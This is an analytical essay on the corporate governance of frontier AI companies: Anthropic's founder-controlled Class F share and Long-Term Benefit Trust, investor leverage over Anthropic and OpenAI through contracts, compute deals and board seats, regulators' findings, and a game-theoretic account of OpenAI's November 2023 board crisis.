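Class F is a single share whose voting weight changes so that it always has 50.1 percent of the general vote. At many founder-led companies, such as Meta, each of the founder's shares carries extra votes, so a founder who sells enough shares eventually loses control. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, Anthropic's founders would keep control even if they sold their own stock or the company issued much more. If Amazon sells its non-voting stock to the public, the new Class A shares will dilute the votes of other Class A holders but not those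 of the founders.

Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share. Four of them can therefore decide most matters, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, although some need a larger majority. If no majority forms, the share generally follows the Class A shareholders' vote. Dario Amodei cannot control Anthropic's general votes alone, but he and his sister need only two of the other five founders to form a majority.

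This may be a weaker check than seven people would normally provide. The Straits Times reported that the seven have worked together since the company began and that some have known each other for more than a decade. They also left OpenAI at about the same time. They may argue freely in private, but their shared history is a reason not to count them as seven independent judges.

### The deciding seat

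The trust still elects a majority of the board under the new rules, but it no longer chooses all of that majority freely. It elects three directors alone. The other shareholders elect three, and the founders can decide all three contests because Class F has 50.1 percent of the vote. The trust nominates the seventh director but cannot appoint or remove this person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, Head Topics reported. The founders are expected to control that committee.

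Suppose the trust's three directors want to delay a model and three others want to release it, so the seventh director decides. The trust could propose someone known for caution, but the committee could reject candidates until it was offered one it liked. The result would probably be a moderate whom both sides already knew, or a long vacancy. Before the offering, the trustees could have filled Kreps's seat with anyone they wanted. If they had not done so by the time the new rules took effect, they lost the power to fill it alone.

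One advantage of the arrangement is that the seventh director may be freer than anyone else on the board to disagree with both the trustees and the committee, since neither can remove this director without the other. The protection would be strongest for a director who did not care about serving another term.

Daniela Amodei, an Anthropic executive, sits on the committee that nominates the company's directors. Stock exchange rules normally keep executives off such committees, but they exempt companies in which one holder elects most of the directors. Anthropic qualifies because of its trust, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust, which is meant to supervise management, therefore makes it legally possible for a senior manager to help choose directors.

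The trust's influence is more visible in who holds key board roles. The Standard reported that Narasimhan and Liddell were the members of the board's safety and risk committee, and that Hastings was the lead independent director. Narasimhan should at least be used to waiting for safety evidence, because Novartis cannot sell a drug until regulators have judged that evidence.

### Who can overrule the trust

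Anthropic described the trust as an experiment and wanted to be able to correct mistakes in it. Before the offering, the trustees and the stockholders could agree to change its terms, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The trustees and the directors could also do so until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A sufficiently large majority of stockholders could change the terms even if the trustees objected. Anthropic called this a failsafe and said the required majority would rise as the trust became more powerful.

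Critics thought the failsafe might make the trust useless. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on AI Lab Watch, argued that Anthropic had not shown publicly that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. If stockholders can abolish a trust, its trustees have a reason not to provoke them, so this power may restrain the trustees even if stockholders never use it. An outsider who saw no conflict between trustees and investors could not tell whether the trustees agreed with the investors or were afraid to oppose them.

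The critic later obtained Anthropic's charter from the state of Delaware. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, shareholders had to reach the charter's "Transfer Approval Threshold" to change the parts that concern the trust. The critic found nothing worse in the document and was slightly reassured, but did not withdraw any earlier concerns.

Loops found that by October 2026 the charter no longer contained any provision that let other shareholders override the trust. They could convert the trust's share into ordinary stock, but only with the trust's consent and the approval of large majorities in several share classes. Any way of dissolving the trust without its consent therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. A separate voting agreement, also secret, might have limited whom the trust could appoint.

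Earlier that year, Fortune (2026) covered an academic paper that judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but warned that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. Anthropic's funders were therefore the people best placed to remove its overseer at the time.

The offering changed who has this power. After reading the October prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. This gives Class E, which otherwise looks unimportant, a large role. The conditions for amending the trust's share are separate from the rules for ordinary votes, and the prospectus refers readers to its chapters on governance and capital stock for the details.

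All investors together have 49.9 percent of the vote on general matters, so they cannot outvote Founder LLC. If the Class F share counts the same way in votes about the trust, investors now cannot overrule the trustees unless the founders join them.

The employees are therefore an important check on the founders. Many of them joined Anthropic because of its safety mission and might refuse to help weaken the trust. But the founders are their bosses, and employees who own stock or options lose money when the company delays a model. Their vote is likely to protect the trust best when safety is plainly at stake and they have little to lose.

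The trustees elect one another and have no beneficiaries who can sue them, so they could be captured, for instance by a government or by a group with an extreme view of AI. Someone outside the trust should be able to overrule them if that happens. It is less clear that the founders and employees should have this power, because they run the company that the trust is supposed to check.

### What the founders gain

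Anthropic says its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times. They have understood the dangers of AI for longer than most investors, and a public company without such stewards could face shareholders who wanted faster releases. The founders have also pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, according to Head Topics, which makes them less likely to vote out of greed.

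The founders still have a great deal of money at stake. Financial Express listed their Class A holdings, which total about 1.7 billion shares, including some stock options. At the offering price of $83, these were worth about $141 billion, or some $20 billion per founder. Giving away 80 percent would leave each with about $4 billion. A founder who wants to give money away still has a reason to care about the share price, because a higher price means more money for charity.

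Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO is a win for venture* valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, counting all potential shares. On that basis, the founders own a little over 9 percent of the company but control more than half of the general vote. Class F gives them 50.1 percent, and their Class A shares add to that. If they held a tenth of the Class A votes, for example, their total would be about 55 percent.

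Hermalin and Weisbach's model fits these events fairly well. The founders asked for more control after a period of spectacular growth, when investors would have hated to lose them, and buyers accepted the terms without an obvious discount. Protos reported that Anthropic warned buyers they could not swing a vote "regardless of how they vote". The shares still sold for more than the $70 to $78 the company had first suggested, according to *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026). The model does not establish that the founders wanted a weaker overseer, because they could have asked for the same control out of a sincere fear of what impatient shareholders would do.

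Since the offering, the trustees have had much less to fear from investors and much more reason to stay on good terms with the founders. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told reporters that the trust can hold Anthropic to account on matters such as safety only up to a point, according to Head Topics. The trust probably reaches that limit around the point when four of the founders agree that the trustees have gone too far and the employees believe them.

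The founders' control can also end. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it, Libnanews reported. Class A shareholders will then decide general matters and elect the directors the trust does not. The board will also divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard, so a hostile buyer could not replace all the directors at one meeting.

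The trust will keep its own seats. Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic from then on, because no founders will be left to outvote anyone. The trustees at that time will have been chosen through a chain of yearly elections that began with five people Anthropic's board chose in 2023.

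## Money and contracts: how investors gain control without votes

Amazon and Google hold non-voting stock in Anthropic, so they lack formal control, which is the legal right to decide. But a funder can still gain real control, the ability to determine what a company actually does, through a contract that makes some decisions too expensive for the board.

Investors rarely ask for the right to order a product's release, and they may not need it. A board that delays a model needs money to run the company in the meantime and computing power for further tests, and a contract can give a funder control over both.

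### The power to block other choices

A protective provision is a contract or charter term that lets an investor block specific company actions. Investors commonly ask for a veto over selling the company, borrowing above a certain amount, or issuing stock that would be paid before their own. These vetoes do not cover the release of a model, but they can make a release harder to postpone. A company that postpones one may have to replace the lost revenue, and an investor who can block both new stock and new debt can block the usual ways of raising that money.

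The Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears many major disputes about American companies, considered an investor of this kind in *Basho v. Georgetown* (2018). Basho, a database software company, was running out of money. Georgetown, an investment firm, held preferred stock that let it veto new financing. It used the veto and other pressure to keep rival investors away, then offered its own money on harsh terms. Basho's board had no realistic alternative and accepted in January 2014. The company later collapsed, and earlier investors sued.

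Vice Chancellor Travis Laster ruled that Georgetown had controlled Basho for the purposes of that financing, because it had used its veto to remove Basho's other options and steer the company into one particular deal. Holding a veto, or using it to refuse something, does not by itself make an investor a controller. Laster also listed facts that can add to a finding of control, such as close ties to directors or managers, or being a key customer or supplier. As a controller, Georgetown owed the other shareholders a fair deal, and it had to pay damages because it had not given them one.

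Suppose a cloud company supplies most of an AI company's chips and can veto the sale of new stock. If it blocked all other funding until the AI company released a delayed model, it would be acting much like Georgetown. Merely insisting on payment for its chips would not be comparable, even though the effect on a company short of cash might be similar.

Delaware narrowed its definition of a controlling stockholder in March 2025. To qualify, an investor must now hold a majority of the votes, have the right to choose a majority of the board, or hold at least a third of the votes and have the power to manage the company. Investors with non-voting stock will hardly ever meet any of these tests. *Basho* still describes well how a contract can give an investor control, but shareholders will find it harder to hold such an investor responsible.

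### Money that arrives in stages

Investors who promise a large sum often pay it in instalments, each tied to a milestone such as a revenue figure, a working data center or a product release. Suppose an AI company has $6 billion in cash and spends $1 billion a month more than it earns. An investor has promised it another $10 billion when it releases its next model, provided it does so within five months. The company plans to release the model in four months, when it will have $2 billion left.

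Its safety committee then finds a problem that would take three months to investigate. The first month of delay costs the company $1 billion, which it can afford. The second month costs another $1 billion and makes the company miss the deadline, so it loses its right to the $10 billion. By the end of that month it has no cash left to pay for the third. The second month of delay therefore costs eleven times as much as the first, even though the danger that worried the committee has not changed.

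The company could make its cash last a year by halving its monthly losses immediately. It could look for other investors, unless the current one can veto new stock. It could also ask for a later deadline. The investor might well agree, but would then be deciding whether the company had enough money to follow its safety committee's advice.

The investor could also ask for a lower share price in return. If its $10 billion was going to buy 100 million shares at $100 each, a price of $80 would give it 125 million. The delay would then leave the existing shareholders with a smaller percentage of the company, and some might complain to the board. A better contract would extend the deadline automatically whenever the safety committee ordered a delay.

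Anthropic is far from this position. It has a large cash reserve, and its operating loss for the first half of 2026 was only $693 million, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. OpenAI is closer, because at its third-quarter rate of losses, the first $11 billion from its latest funding round would last about three months.

Some contracts also let a funder take back money or charge more for it. Having to repay money can hurt a company more than losing a future instalment, because the company may already have spent it. Anthropic's agreement with the chip company Broadcom includes a mild form of repricing, under which Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of debt notes in place of cash rent for its chips. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the notes normally carry 9 percent interest, but 13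 percent if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period". On $5 billion of notes, the difference would be $200 million a year before compounding, which is unlikely to change a safety decision at a company of Anthropic's size.

Investors have good reasons to want these rights. Once they have handed over $10 billion, managers could waste it or issue new stock that ranks ahead of theirs. Vetoes protect their stake, and paying in instalments limits their losses if the business fails. Without such protection, they would demand a lower price or decline to invest. They also stand to lose heavily if an unsafe model causes a disaster, so they will sometimes want the same delay as the safety committee. But a release deadline penalizes a late company equally whether the delay comes from caution or bad management.

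### OpenAI's investors and its structure

In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's investors made their funding conditional on changes to how the company was overseen. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, less than a year after the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Press reports at the time said the investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. The company was then planning to end the nonprofit's control over its business.

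SoftBank set a similar condition in the spring of 2025. The journalist Garrison Lovely (2025) reported in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* that SoftBank had invested $30 billion with the right to claw back $10 billion if the restructuring did not go ahead. According to SoftBank's own announcement, it would instead reduce a later payment if the restructuring was not complete by the end of 2025. In both accounts, a third of SoftBank's money depended on a change in how OpenAI was governed.

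Former employees, charities and Nobel laureates objected to the plan, which the attorneys general of California and Delaware could block. On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Ten days later, in a letter that Lovely obtained, its lawyers told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that "many potential investors in OpenAI's recent funding rounds declined to invest" because of the company's unusual governance.

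Lovely thought the claim that some investors had refused to invest contradicted a Bloomberg report that investors had offered more money than OpenAI wanted in the October round. Both could be true, since some investors can decline a round even when others offer more than enough. But if OpenAI filled the round anyway, the refusals are a weaker reason for changing its structure.

The lawyers also confirmed that the nonprofit would be able to dismiss the new company's directors. This did not seem to trouble SoftBank. Its finance chief said of the revised plan that "nothing has really changed" from SoftBank's perspective. SoftBank may have cared less about who appointed the directors than about its returns, which the new structure would no longer cap.

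The nonprofit's board was therefore negotiating over its own powers while billions of dollars depended on the result. This is the clearest known case of funding terms applying directly to an AI company's overseer. It does not prove capture, because the directors may have believed that OpenAI could not pursue its mission without the capital. The outcome also suggests that others besides investors had influence, since the attorneys general, who had no money at stake, secured terms that kept the nonprofit in charge of appointing the board.

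### Microsoft as OpenAI's only supplier

Microsoft had more kinds of influence over OpenAI than any other funder. According to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), in 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion and became the exclusive provider of OpenAI's technology to businesses, and OpenAI agreed to run only on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Microsoft's total investment later passed $13 billion.

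An exclusive supplier of computing power can affect safety without threatening to cut the company off. If it delivers less than the company needs, managers must divide the supply among serving paying customers, training new models and running safety tests. The tests bring in no revenue, so they are easy to cut. A supplier that also sells competing models has another reason to keep scarce chips for itself.

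OpenAI eventually needed more computing capacity than Microsoft could provide, and the relationship became strained. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply new capacity in exchange for a right of first refusal, which required OpenAI to offer Microsoft the business first. Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025, but OpenAI committed to spend $250 billion on Azure, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* (2025).

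OpenAI (2025) began its account of the October agreement by saying that Microsoft supported its restructuring. OpenAI needed that support before SoftBank's year-end deadline because Microsoft would have to exchange its existing rights for shares in the new company. Microsoft received its shares and kept access to OpenAI's models until 2032. SoftBank's deadline probably strengthened Microsoft's bargaining position, although the two investors did not need to coordinate.

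### A seat without a vote

Microsoft also had an observer on OpenAI's board for a few months. In November 2023, the board dismissed Altman, and Microsoft offered to hire the staff who wanted to follow him. A reconstituted board then gave Microsoft an observer seat, which Dee Templeton, a Microsoft vice president, filled.

An investor's board observer hears about a plan to delay a model while the directors are still discussing it. Depending on the confidentiality terms, the investor may then have time to lobby the chief executive or prepare a commercial response. Directors may also speak less frankly about a dangerous product when their largest investor is in the room. They can ask the observer to leave for sensitive subjects, but the observer will then know there is something sensitive to discuss.

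Microsoft gave up its observer seat in July 2024, telling OpenAI that the new board had made significant progress and that an observer was no longer necessary. Competition authorities were examining the partnership at the time, which gave Microsoft another reason to leave. OpenAI said it would hold regular meetings with its main partners and investors instead, so Microsoft may have kept its access to information even though it no longer sat in on board discussions.

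Some investors negotiate for information rights, which entitle them to regular reports, or consultation rights, which require the company to hear them before it makes certain decisions. A consulted investor may have more influence than a board observer, because managers can change a proposal before the directors see it. For example, managers might cut a month of testing from a release plan after consulting an investor, and the directors could then approve the plan without knowing about the cut.

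### The board's power to declare AGI

OpenAI's early agreements gave its nonprofit board an unusual power over Microsoft, OpenAI's largest funder: the board would decide when OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Microsoft's license covered only technology that came before AGI, so Microsoft would have no commercial rights to an AGI system and would gain no direct revenue from its quick release.

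This power weakened in stages. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), traces the changes through the companies' announcements. According to documents that The Information described in December 2024, a 2023 agreement defined AGI as systems able to generate the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. Under that definition, even an extremely capable system would not let the board end Microsoft's rights unless it could also generate those profits.

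The October 2025 agreement required an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI. Transformer noted that nobody had explained how the panel would work or what definition it would use. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) both took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied.

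| Term | 2019 to 2024 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Azure only | Other clouds allowed; $250 billion commitment to Azure | OpenAI can sell through any cloud; its products normally ship first on Azure |
| Microsoft's license | Technology before AGI | Models and products until 2032, even after AGI | Until 2032, no longer exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Reportedly 20% of revenue | Reportedly about 20%, until a panel verifies AGI | Same percentage until 2030, up to a total cap |
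| Who decides whether OpenAI has reached AGI | The nonprofit's board | OpenAI, subject to the panel | The decision no longer affects the payments |

It is unclear how much protection the board lost. Declaring AGI in 2023 would have taken away Microsoft's license while OpenAI still depended on Microsoft's computers, so the board had strong reasons not to do it. The old clause could also have tempted OpenAI to declare AGI early to escape its payments, a temptation the new terms remove. But the board no longer has a known contractual way to keep OpenAI's most powerful systems out of Microsoft's products.

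### What Microsoft gains from OpenAI's sales

A funder that receives a share of revenue has a financial interest in when products are released. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft has confirmed that Microsoft receives 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue. If it does, a delay that cost OpenAI $1 billion in sales would cost Microsoft $200 million. But if the payments were going to reach their cap anyway, Microsoft would receive the same total a little later.

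Microsoft also earns money from OpenAI's use of Azure. Ámbito reported that Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI brought in $10 billion in the three months to September 2026, nearly 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue, and that OpenAI owed it another $7.2 billion for past transactions. Microsoft did not say how much of the $10 billion came from revenue sharing and how much from cloud services.

Microsoft and OpenAI depend on each other. About 70 percent of Microsoft's AI revenue comes from OpenAI, according to Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*. Cutting OpenAI off would badly hurt Microsoft, so OpenAI's directors need not take such a threat very seriously. But Microsoft also has more reason to object if the directors pause OpenAI's work for a long time. Microsoft's interests are increasingly those of a supplier. Its stake in OpenAI had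 fallen from about 27 percent to 24 percent by September 2026, appgefahren's *Microsoft* reported, while its sales to the company kept growing.

OpenAI can now get computing power from suppliers other than Microsoft. When Amazon joined the February 2026 funding round and OpenAI agreed to use Amazon's chips, Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft. Two months later, Microsoft agreed that OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud. When a company has several large suppliers, its board has more of them to satisfy, but no single supplier can cut off all its computing power.

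### Amazon and Google at Anthropic

Amazon and Google have fewer legal powers at Anthropic than Microsoft once had at OpenAI. Neither is Anthropic's only supplier, and Amazon has no board observer. Their money still came with conditions. Nolan (2026) reported that Google committed up to $40 billion in April 2026, with $10 billion immediate and $30 billion dependent on milestones. Rijo found that the contracts let Google tie the $30 billion to revenue targets.

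In its own deal that month, Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and promised up to $20 billion more if the company met commercial milestones, according to The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic*. NDTV Profit reported that by October the prospectus described $15 billion of further financing, which Amazon will release in $5 billion portions as Anthropic reaches set amounts of computing capacity.

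A delayed model could make Anthropic miss one of Google's revenue targets, but Anthropic could keep installing chips and collecting money from Amazon. Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets in the contracts it published, so outsiders cannot tell how close it is to missing one. It may have met some of them already, because its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was higher than in the whole first half.

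The stock offering also weakened both funders' influence. It raised about twice the $45 billion that Google and Amazon had made conditional, and the proceeds do not depend on any milestone. Conditions on funding give investors the most influence when a company cannot raise money elsewhere, and Anthropic clearly could in November 2026.

Anthropic's spending commitments are harder to escape. It must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Together with its $110 billion commitment to Amazon, that averages about $2.3 billion a month while the two overlap. If Anthropic spends less than it promised Amazon, it must pay the difference, and it can cancel the agreement only if Amazon seriously breaks it.

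These terms guarantee the investor sales. Unlike a veto over new stock, they do not protect its money from misuse. A supplier can reasonably want such a guarantee before it builds data centers largely for one customer, as Amazon has done for Anthropic. But the terms also mean that Anthropic's directors cannot save much on computing by pausing the company's work.

The cloud companies also control part of Anthropic's access to customers, since Anthropic makes nearly half its sales through them. It paid its sales partners, including the three cloud companies, $2.7 billion more in fees in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

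Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms, and might use what they learn about its operations to compete with it. If they learned early that Anthropic was holding back a model, they could offer its customers their own models instead. Anthropic's directors would have to consider that holding the model back might help a rival that was also one of the company's largest shareholders.

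Amazon's financial interest in Anthropic is larger than its current shareholding because it also holds notes that it can convert into stock. Lichtenberg reported that converting all of them would raise its stake from about 15 percent to 23.6 percent. Amazon can convert them only while its stake is no more than 12 percent. The new shares would carry no votes, but Amazon would gain or lose more from each of Anthropic's decisions.

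Anthropic's management has also gained votes through contracts. Two charities that own Anthropic stock have given Dario Amodei irrevocable proxies to vote their shares, according to Rijo. The proxies add little for now because the founders already control the general vote.

### What the competition authorities found

The US Federal Trade Commission, under its chair Lina Khan, opened an inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. In January 2025 its staff reported that the cloud companies had received equity, shares of revenue and certain rights of consultation, control and exclusivity. The AI companies had to spend a large part of the investment on their investors' cloud services.

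The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for other developers to obtain chips and engineers, and costly for the AI companies to change suppliers. They also worried about the sensitive technical and business information that the cloud companies received. They were studying competition, not whether an investor had influenced a safety decision, and they did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, Khan said the stakes created "the deep kind of conflicts" regulators had worried about, Lichtenberg reported.

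Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had to decide how much control the investors had, because it can review a partnership only if the partnership counts as a merger. British law distinguishes three levels of control. A company has material influence if it can affect another's policy, de facto control if it determines that policy in practice, and a controlling interest if it holds most of the votes. Moving from one level to the next can count as a new merger.

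In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 and still had a high level of it, but did not control OpenAI's commercial policy. Because Microsoft's influence had not become control, there was no new merger to review. The CMA took into account that OpenAI had recently become less dependent on Microsoft for computing power.

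In September 2024, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority closed its inquiry into Amazon's partnership with Anthropic because Anthropic's British business was too small for the partnership to qualify for review. It therefore did not have to settle how much influence Amazon had. In November 2024, it closed its inquiry into Google's partnership with Anthropic after finding that Google had not gained material influence over the company.

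In their letter to Bonta, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that Microsoft had never controlled OpenAI, either in its corporate governance or under antitrust law. They also insisted that the two companies had always negotiated at arm's length, which Lovely doubted because Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, were so close. The statement about control agrees with the CMA's decision two months earlier, but the CMA had also found that Microsoft had a high level of influence over OpenAI's commercial policy, which normally includes when a company sells its products.

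## The threat to leave: OpenAI's board in November 2023

Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI by November 2023, but neither it nor any other investor had a seat on the nonprofit's board. The directors could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, without anyone's permission (Confino, 2023, *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*). They dismissed him on a Friday, but by the following Tuesday night they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

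### From Friday to Tuesday

The board had six members. Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever all worked at OpenAI. The other three were independent directors, and none held equity in the company, according to OpenAI (2023). Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer website Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner worked at a Georgetown University research center on security and technology.

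On November 17, Sutskever and the independent directors removed Altman as chief executive and as a director. Brockman, who chaired the board, was not at the meeting and lost his position as chair. The directors announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Fan and Nguyen report that, according to Brockman, she was the only manager who had known in advance. Brockman resigned that day, and three more people left, including the research director Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

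Investors spent Saturday pressing for Altman's return. Fortune (2023) reported that the board had not consulted them and that some were considering legal action against it. The dismissal also endangered a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so this was a rare chance for employees to cash out. According to press reports that Saturday, the board already wanted Altman and Brockman back.

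On Sunday, however, the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, who had run the video-streaming service Twitch. A proposal to merge OpenAI with Anthropic, with Dario Amodei in charge, also failed within about two days.

On Monday Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory there. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees, or 738 of 770 by later counts, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever now said that he "deeply regrets" what he had done (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023).

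By Tuesday, November 21, Altman was negotiating his return. Late that night OpenAI announced an agreement in principle that would give him and Brockman their jobs back but not their board seats. D'Angelo would stay on the board, joined by Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner lost their seats.

### What the directors had against Altman

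In a 2024 interview, Toner accused Altman of "outright lying to the board", according to Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. She said, for example, that the directors had learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT. In 2026, she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the board had dismissed Altman for a "pattern of behavior" that included resisting its oversight, rather than for any single event, Fortune (2026) reported.

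McCauley testified that the nonprofit's structure could resist investor pressure only if managers kept the board informed. She and her colleagues doubted they could believe what Altman told them, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

Some of the evidence came from Altman's own executives. Sutskever spent a year collecting examples of Altman's alleged dishonesty in a 52-page document, and he and Murati had long discussed removing Altman, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things, as reported in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

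These accounts agree, but all four witnesses had either removed Altman or complained about him. Sutskever has since founded a competing laboratory, but he still owns about $7 billion of OpenAI stock, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, so he had a financial reason not to damage the company's chief executive.

A committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary, but not the full report. WilmerHale found that trust had broken down between Altman and the directors, and that their public statement had accurately described their reasons for firing him, but this does not establish that he had misled them.

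WilmerHale also concluded that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, so the popular story that the board acted to stop a reckless company is probably wrong, or at least too simple. The dispute still affected the board's ability to oversee safety, because directors who cannot trust their chief executive's reports will not know whether a model is safe.

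### Why legal control was not enough

The investors had little chance of overruling the board in court. OpenAI had warned them to treat their investments like donations, and the for-profit company's operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit, as Public Citizen (2024), a consumer advocacy group, noted in a letter to California's attorney general.

The employees were harder to resist. The board could decide who ran OpenAI but could not make anyone work there, and California law generally lets employees join a competitor. Microsoft was an unusually practical place for them to go. Its contracts already gave it OpenAI's technology and it owned the computers OpenAI ran on, so the employees could have continued much of their work there.

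A small game with invented payoffs shows how the threat to leave defeated the board. Higher payoffs are better, and the board's payoffs measure how well the directors think each outcome serves OpenAI's mission.

| Outcome | Board | Staff | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman stays out, staff remain | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Altman returns, most directors leave | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| Altman stays out, staff join Microsoft | −20 | 60 | 70 |
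| Altman stays out, staff scatter to other companies | 0 | 30 | 10 |

The board does worst if the staff join Microsoft, because the same people then build similar systems where the nonprofit has no authority.

If Microsoft makes no offer, employees who quit must find jobs separately, which is worth 30 to them, while staying is worth 40. Their threat is a bluff, and the board can ignore it and get 100. If Microsoft offers everyone a job, quitting is worth 60, so the threat becomes believable. The board then gets −20 if it refuses to take Altman back and 40 if it does, so it takes him back. Microsoft's result improves from 60 to 100, and it does not have to hire anyone.

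Testimony by Microsoft's Satya Nadella fits this ranking. The American Bazaar reported that he had worried the staff would leave en masse, which he thought would be bad for both companies. Fortune (2023) pointed out that hiring them all might also have looked like a merger to competition authorities. But according to Courthouse News, he believed Microsoft would still have a position in AI if OpenAI collapsed. He could therefore make the offer seriously while hoping nobody would accept it.

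### How many people the board could lose

The board might have tolerated some departures. Suppose its payoff from holding firm is 100 − 120*s*, where *s* is the share of staff who leave, so that it falls from 100 if nobody leaves to −20 if everybody joins Microsoft. If taking Altman back is worth 40, the board should hold firm only if it expects to lose less than half the staff, or 350 people out of 700. If those who left would go to many different employers instead, the payoff would be 100 − 100*s*, and the board could lose up to 60 percent of the staff before taking Altman back became the better choice.

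If Microsoft hires the people who leave, the directors' payoff falls to zero when five-sixths of the staff, about 583 people, have gone. After that, the directors control a company with less than a sixth of its staff, and would do better if it closed and its people scattered. Nearly 670 people signed the letter, and if all of them had left, the payoff would have been about −15.

When employees own shares, a much smaller number of departures can lead everyone to leave. Suppose each employee has $1 million of shares, which they lose if they quit and which fall in value in proportion to the fraction of staff who leave. Microsoft promises to replace the full $1 million, but for each employee the trouble and uncertainty of moving are as bad as losing $200,000. An employee who expects everyone else to stay is better off staying. If they expect 20 percent of the staff to leave, they expect their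 shares to be worth only $800,000, so quitting is just as good. If they expect more than that to leave, quitting is better.

In this example, 140 people determined to leave can lead all 700 to go, although the board could easily have coped with losing just those 140. The tipping point is the cost of moving divided by the value of each employee's shares. It rises to 50 percent if each employee has $400,000 of shares and falls to 5 percent if each has $4 million. Employees without shares would have no financial reason to follow their colleagues.

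All of this depends on the new employer replacing the shares. A Microsoft executive said that OpenAI's employees could join on the same compensation, according to a news report that Public Citizen cited, but it is unclear whether that included their equity. If Microsoft had not replaced any of it, employees with large shareholdings would have had a strong reason to stay. They might still have signed the letter, because signing carried little risk and Altman's return would rescue the share sale. Employees could also see from the letter how many others were prepared to leave.

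Nobody knows how many employees would have left. The directors could have waited to find out, but each day of waiting risked losing people for good. Sutskever's reversal is informative because he still believed his own complaints about Altman. According to Fortune, he testified in 2026 that he had signed the letter to keep the company from being destroyed, but also that Altman's conduct was bad for any grand goal. Even after he changed sides, the three independent directors could have outvoted him.

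### The case that capital captured the board

Public Citizen saw the reversal as a victory for OpenAI's for-profit business over its nonprofit. Its letter cited pressure from investors, Microsoft's offer, the employees' interest in the share sale and the observer seat Microsoft received afterward. Three directors had lost their seats for doing a board's job, and Public Citizen asked the attorney general to investigate whether the nonprofit still had any control.

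Later evidence has strengthened part of this case. Text messages from November 21, presented at the 2026 trial, show that Altman asked Microsoft executives about possible directors while he was negotiating his return, according to GeekWire. Nadella acknowledged that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 candidates. The Microsoft group vetoed at least two, and one of the 14 later joined the board, WIRED reported. Nadella called these suggestions and said the board could have ignored them. The board had the legal right to do so, but little practical power to refuse that week.

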